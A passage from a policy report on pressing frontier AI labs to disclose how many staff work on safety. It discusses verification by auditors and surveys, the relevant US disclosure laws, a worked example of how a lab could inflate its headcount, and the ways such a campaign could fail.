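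The compute figure needs a definition as strict as the one for staff. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. In their example of a disclosure, capabilities research takes 66% of all compute, other research 4%, and classifiers that check for misuse another 4%. They concede that a determined cheat could defeat their basic method, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to verify the slowdown they have in mind, which would cut capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%. But if the error is 6% of all compute, it is larger than the 4% share for other research. Comparing the compute figure with headcount can therefore expose crude relabelling of staff, but it can't settle a dispute over a few people.

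### Who should check the number

An outside auditor with the staff lists can give the most accurate answer. The auditor compares this year's list with last year's, asks each new person what they did a year ago, and reads a sample of their recent work. For a hundred or so names, this takes perhaps two weeks. The names stay private, which protects staff from harassment and the lab from recruiters. But the public has to trust the auditor, who may be chosen and paid by the lab, as social media platforms' auditors are.

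Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, to monitor metrics such as the compute split. These evaluators could help check whether a staffing demand is met if the company added a staff list to what they monitor, which would be a small request. Involving several organisations also makes it harder for the lab to pick a friendly one.

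A confidential staff survey can find things that a list can't, such as whether people in safety jobs spend their days on product requests. It is a poor way to measure the safety share, because the people who answer differ from those who don't. In a lab with 90 safety staff among 1,200 people, the true share is 7.5%. If 60% of the safety staff answer but only 30% of the others do, the survey counts 54 safety staff and 333 others, a share of 14%. A better survey would cover only the people on the lab's safety list and ask what they worked on last month. An outside body should run it and publish no result for a group of fewer than about ten, since a manager could guess who said what.

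Fear of retaliation will also affect the answers, especially after OpenAI's firings in autumn 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state's new frontier AI law, SB 315, forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who disclose violations of the law, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting process. An employee who reports a padded headcount would presumably be protected only if the padding also broke the law. Prominent researchers have less to fear than junior engineers because rivals would hire them at once. Curi reports that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed the criticism.

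A public list of names would let anyone check the count, but it carries the greatest risks. Strangers could use it to harass staff, and recruiters could use it to poach them, in a market where pay packages for top researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Labs exaggerate this danger for their famous researchers, whom every rival already knows, but it is real for the engineers who build safeguards, who are also the people outsiders most often miss. A lab could reasonably publish the count for each team and let people choose whether to add their names.

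The best arrangement is an auditor with the full list and a short survey of the people on it. Dean and Larsen suggest that labs publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. As a further check, a lab could easily do the same for 30 randomly chosen people on its safety list, describing their work without naming them, so that readers could judge whether it sounds like safety work.

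### Legal channels that could carry the number

None of the main US disclosure laws for AI companies requires a lab to report how many people work on safety.

| Channel | What a lab must disclose | Independent audit of safety compliance | Safety headcount required |
|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | Total employees, and other staffing measures if they matter to investors | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and transparency reports | No | No |
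| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, plus registration details | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Yearly from 2028 | No |

The securities rules come closest to covering staff. Since 2020, public companies have had to describe their "human capital", meaning their workforce, where it is material to understanding the business. The rule, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Five Years of Evolving Form 10-K Human Capital Disclosures*, covers the number of employees and any staffing measures or objectives the company focuses on in running the business. The company largely decides what is material. According to *Human Capital Disclosure* (2026), lawyers expected the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to issue stricter requirements, but it never did.

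A campaign could still argue that safety staffing is material at a company that markets itself on safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, states that its public benefit purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI. Investors might well want to know how many people work on that. But if Anthropic's managers don't use a safety headcount to run the company, they could easily cite the rule as a reason to leave it out.

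The required total is also a poor denominator. SpaceX, which owns xAI, sold shares to the public in June 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Its total includes people who build rockets. OpenAI's share sale is not expected until 2027.

The SEC is unlikely to help at the moment. In January 2026 it said it wanted to trim these disclosure rules, to avoid what Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements* (2026) calls "an avalanche of immaterial information". The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, expected the SEC to go further and amend or repeal Rule 14a-8, which lets shareholders put proposals on a company's ballot. At Anthropic, a shareholder proposal could attract attention but could not pass against the founders' wishes, because a company they control will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters after the share sale.

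The state laws offer a better opening. According to DLA Piper, SB 53 requires a lab's framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure it carries out its safety processes. A lab could voluntarily include its safety headcount there, and would then have to review it at least once a year. If the lab later changed its definition of safety staff, that might count as a "material modification", which needs a published justification, though the law doesn't define that term. Dean and Larsen recommend the same route for compute, starting with the SB 53 framework and moving as soon as possible to financial filings, where false statements carry real liability.

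A campaign that wants California to require labs to disclose the number can quote the legislature's findings in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), which state that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust.

Illinois's law follows the same template as California's and New York's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but it also requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance each year from 1 January 2028 (DLA Piper, 2026). Neither of the other states requires this (Cooley, 2026). California may follow, since Curi reports that OpenAI gave late support to an auditing bill there.

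The Illinois audit won't produce a headcount by itself. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists duties on risk assessment, cybersecurity, governance and incident reports, but none on staff numbers. But if a lab writes a staffing commitment into its framework, the auditor would have grounds to examine it. Campaigners can't enforce the commitment in court, because the law gives private parties no right to sue.

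These laws are also a reason to use the middle count. The Illinois General Assembly defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A count based on that definition would clearly include staff who test whether a model can help make a weapon, but it would leave out most staff who handle harassment complaints.

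Until a legislature acts, the fastest way to press the demand may be through a lab's own employees. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety to keep their best researchers. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe one case in which employee pressure worked. Employees also know which teams a lab would add to pad its list of safety staff.

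### Checking two years of figures

Suppose a lab reports 80 safety staff among 1,000 people who work on frontier models, a safety share of 8%. A year later it reports 132 out of 1,200, or 11%, and announces that its safety staff has grown by 65%.

During the year it merged its safety teams with two others. One does general training from human feedback, and the other tests new product features for reliability. Both were already part of the total, and their people do the same jobs as before. Item 7 of the model clause obliges the lab to publish this table:

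| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 definition | 80 of 1,000 (8.0%) | 90 of 1,200 (7.5%) |
| Year 2 definition | 118 of 1,000 (11.8%) | 132 of 1,200 (11.0%) |

The share fell on both definitions. The lab found a rise by comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one. Of the 52 people it appears to have added, 42 came with the two teams and 10 are a real increase.

The lab might object that the new definition is better because training from human feedback makes models safer. The lab may be right, and it can use that definition from now on, but then it has to compare 11% with 11.8%.

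If the lab had refused to publish the table, the compute figure would still have been a warning. Suppose safety research used 6% of compute in both years. On the reported headcounts, a safety researcher's compute falls from 73% of a non-safety colleague's to 52%, which is hard to explain if the lab has been investing in safety. If the first year's definition is used for both years, the figure rises slightly, from 73% to 79%. The warning disappears if the lab also reclassifies the two teams' computing jobs. If that raises safety's share of compute to 9%, the relative figure is 80%, which suggests no problem. The lab should therefore restate the compute share whenever it restates the headcount.

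An auditor would find the problem by asking the newcomers what job they did a year ago. Up to 38 of them, the combined size of the two merged teams in the first year, would say they did the same job they do now.

Whether the lab has broken its promise depends on the form of the demand. If it promised that its safety share would never fall, it has narrowly failed, because it needed 96 safety staff to stay at 8% and had 90. Two careful auditors could disagree about six people, so a campaign should set a tolerance beforehand, perhaps one percentage point. The lab would pass with that tolerance. If it promised to explain any fall, it could keep that promise by truthfully reporting that its safety staff grew by an eighth while its total staff grew by a fifth, and saying when it expects to catch up. A campaign should object mainly to the announcement of 11%, since the staffing shortfall is minor.

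### How a campaign can go wrong

The most likely failure is that a lab publishes one number in a blog post, the campaign declares victory, and nobody asks for the figure again. The first number is of little use until there is a second one based on the same definition, so a campaign should thank the lab for publishing but hold off on any praise of its staffing until the following year. It should also make somebody responsible for asking again, which small campaigns tend to forget once the press release is out.

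A lab may also accept the demand and choose the widest count. The hypothetical lab with 4,000 employees could include policy enforcement and security staff and report that 10% of its employees work on safety. The campaign might then find it awkward to criticize a figure it had asked for. It can reduce this problem by letting the lab publish any wider figure, as long as the middle count appears beside it with equal prominence.

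Punishing the lab that discloses is harder to avoid. Anthropic's 6% looks bad next to the one third of research budgets that scientists called for in 2023, even though the 6% is a share of compute, not money. Campaigners can't make that comparison for labs that have published nothing. If the first lab to disclose gets the worst headlines, lawyers at the others will advise them not to disclose.

A campaign can reduce this risk by treating non-disclosure as worse than a low number. It could rank every lab that doesn't disclose below every lab that does. It could also publish the lower end of an outside estimate for each lab that doesn't disclose, clearly labelled, until the lab supplies a better figure. That would give labs a reason to publish, but a badly wrong estimate would damage the campaign's credibility more than the lab's. Low numbers can't be excused forever, so it seems a fair compromise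 to tell labs that the campaign will criticise only missing or misleading figures for the first two years.

The most serious risk is that the labs meet the demand by hiring from independent groups. McAleese's 2025 dataset had about 600 technical safety researchers, 90 of them at the labs. If four labs each hired 50 more and half came from outside groups, those groups would lose 100 of their roughly 510 people, or a fifth. METR, a non-profit with 31 technical staff in that dataset, can't match the labs' pay and could lose much of its capacity to evaluate them. Some of those researchers might do more good inside a lab, with better access to its models, but they could no longer check its claims from outside.

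One remedy is to ask labs in the same clause where their new safety staff came from, with separate figures for rival labs, non-profits, government and other fields. These figures would help show whether a lab is adding people to the field, for example by training physicists or security engineers for safety work, or mostly moving them around by hiring from non-profits. Another remedy is to let labs meet part of a future minimum by paying for posts at independent groups. The money should go through a common fund that the labs don't control, because otherwise they would choose which of their critics could afford to hire.
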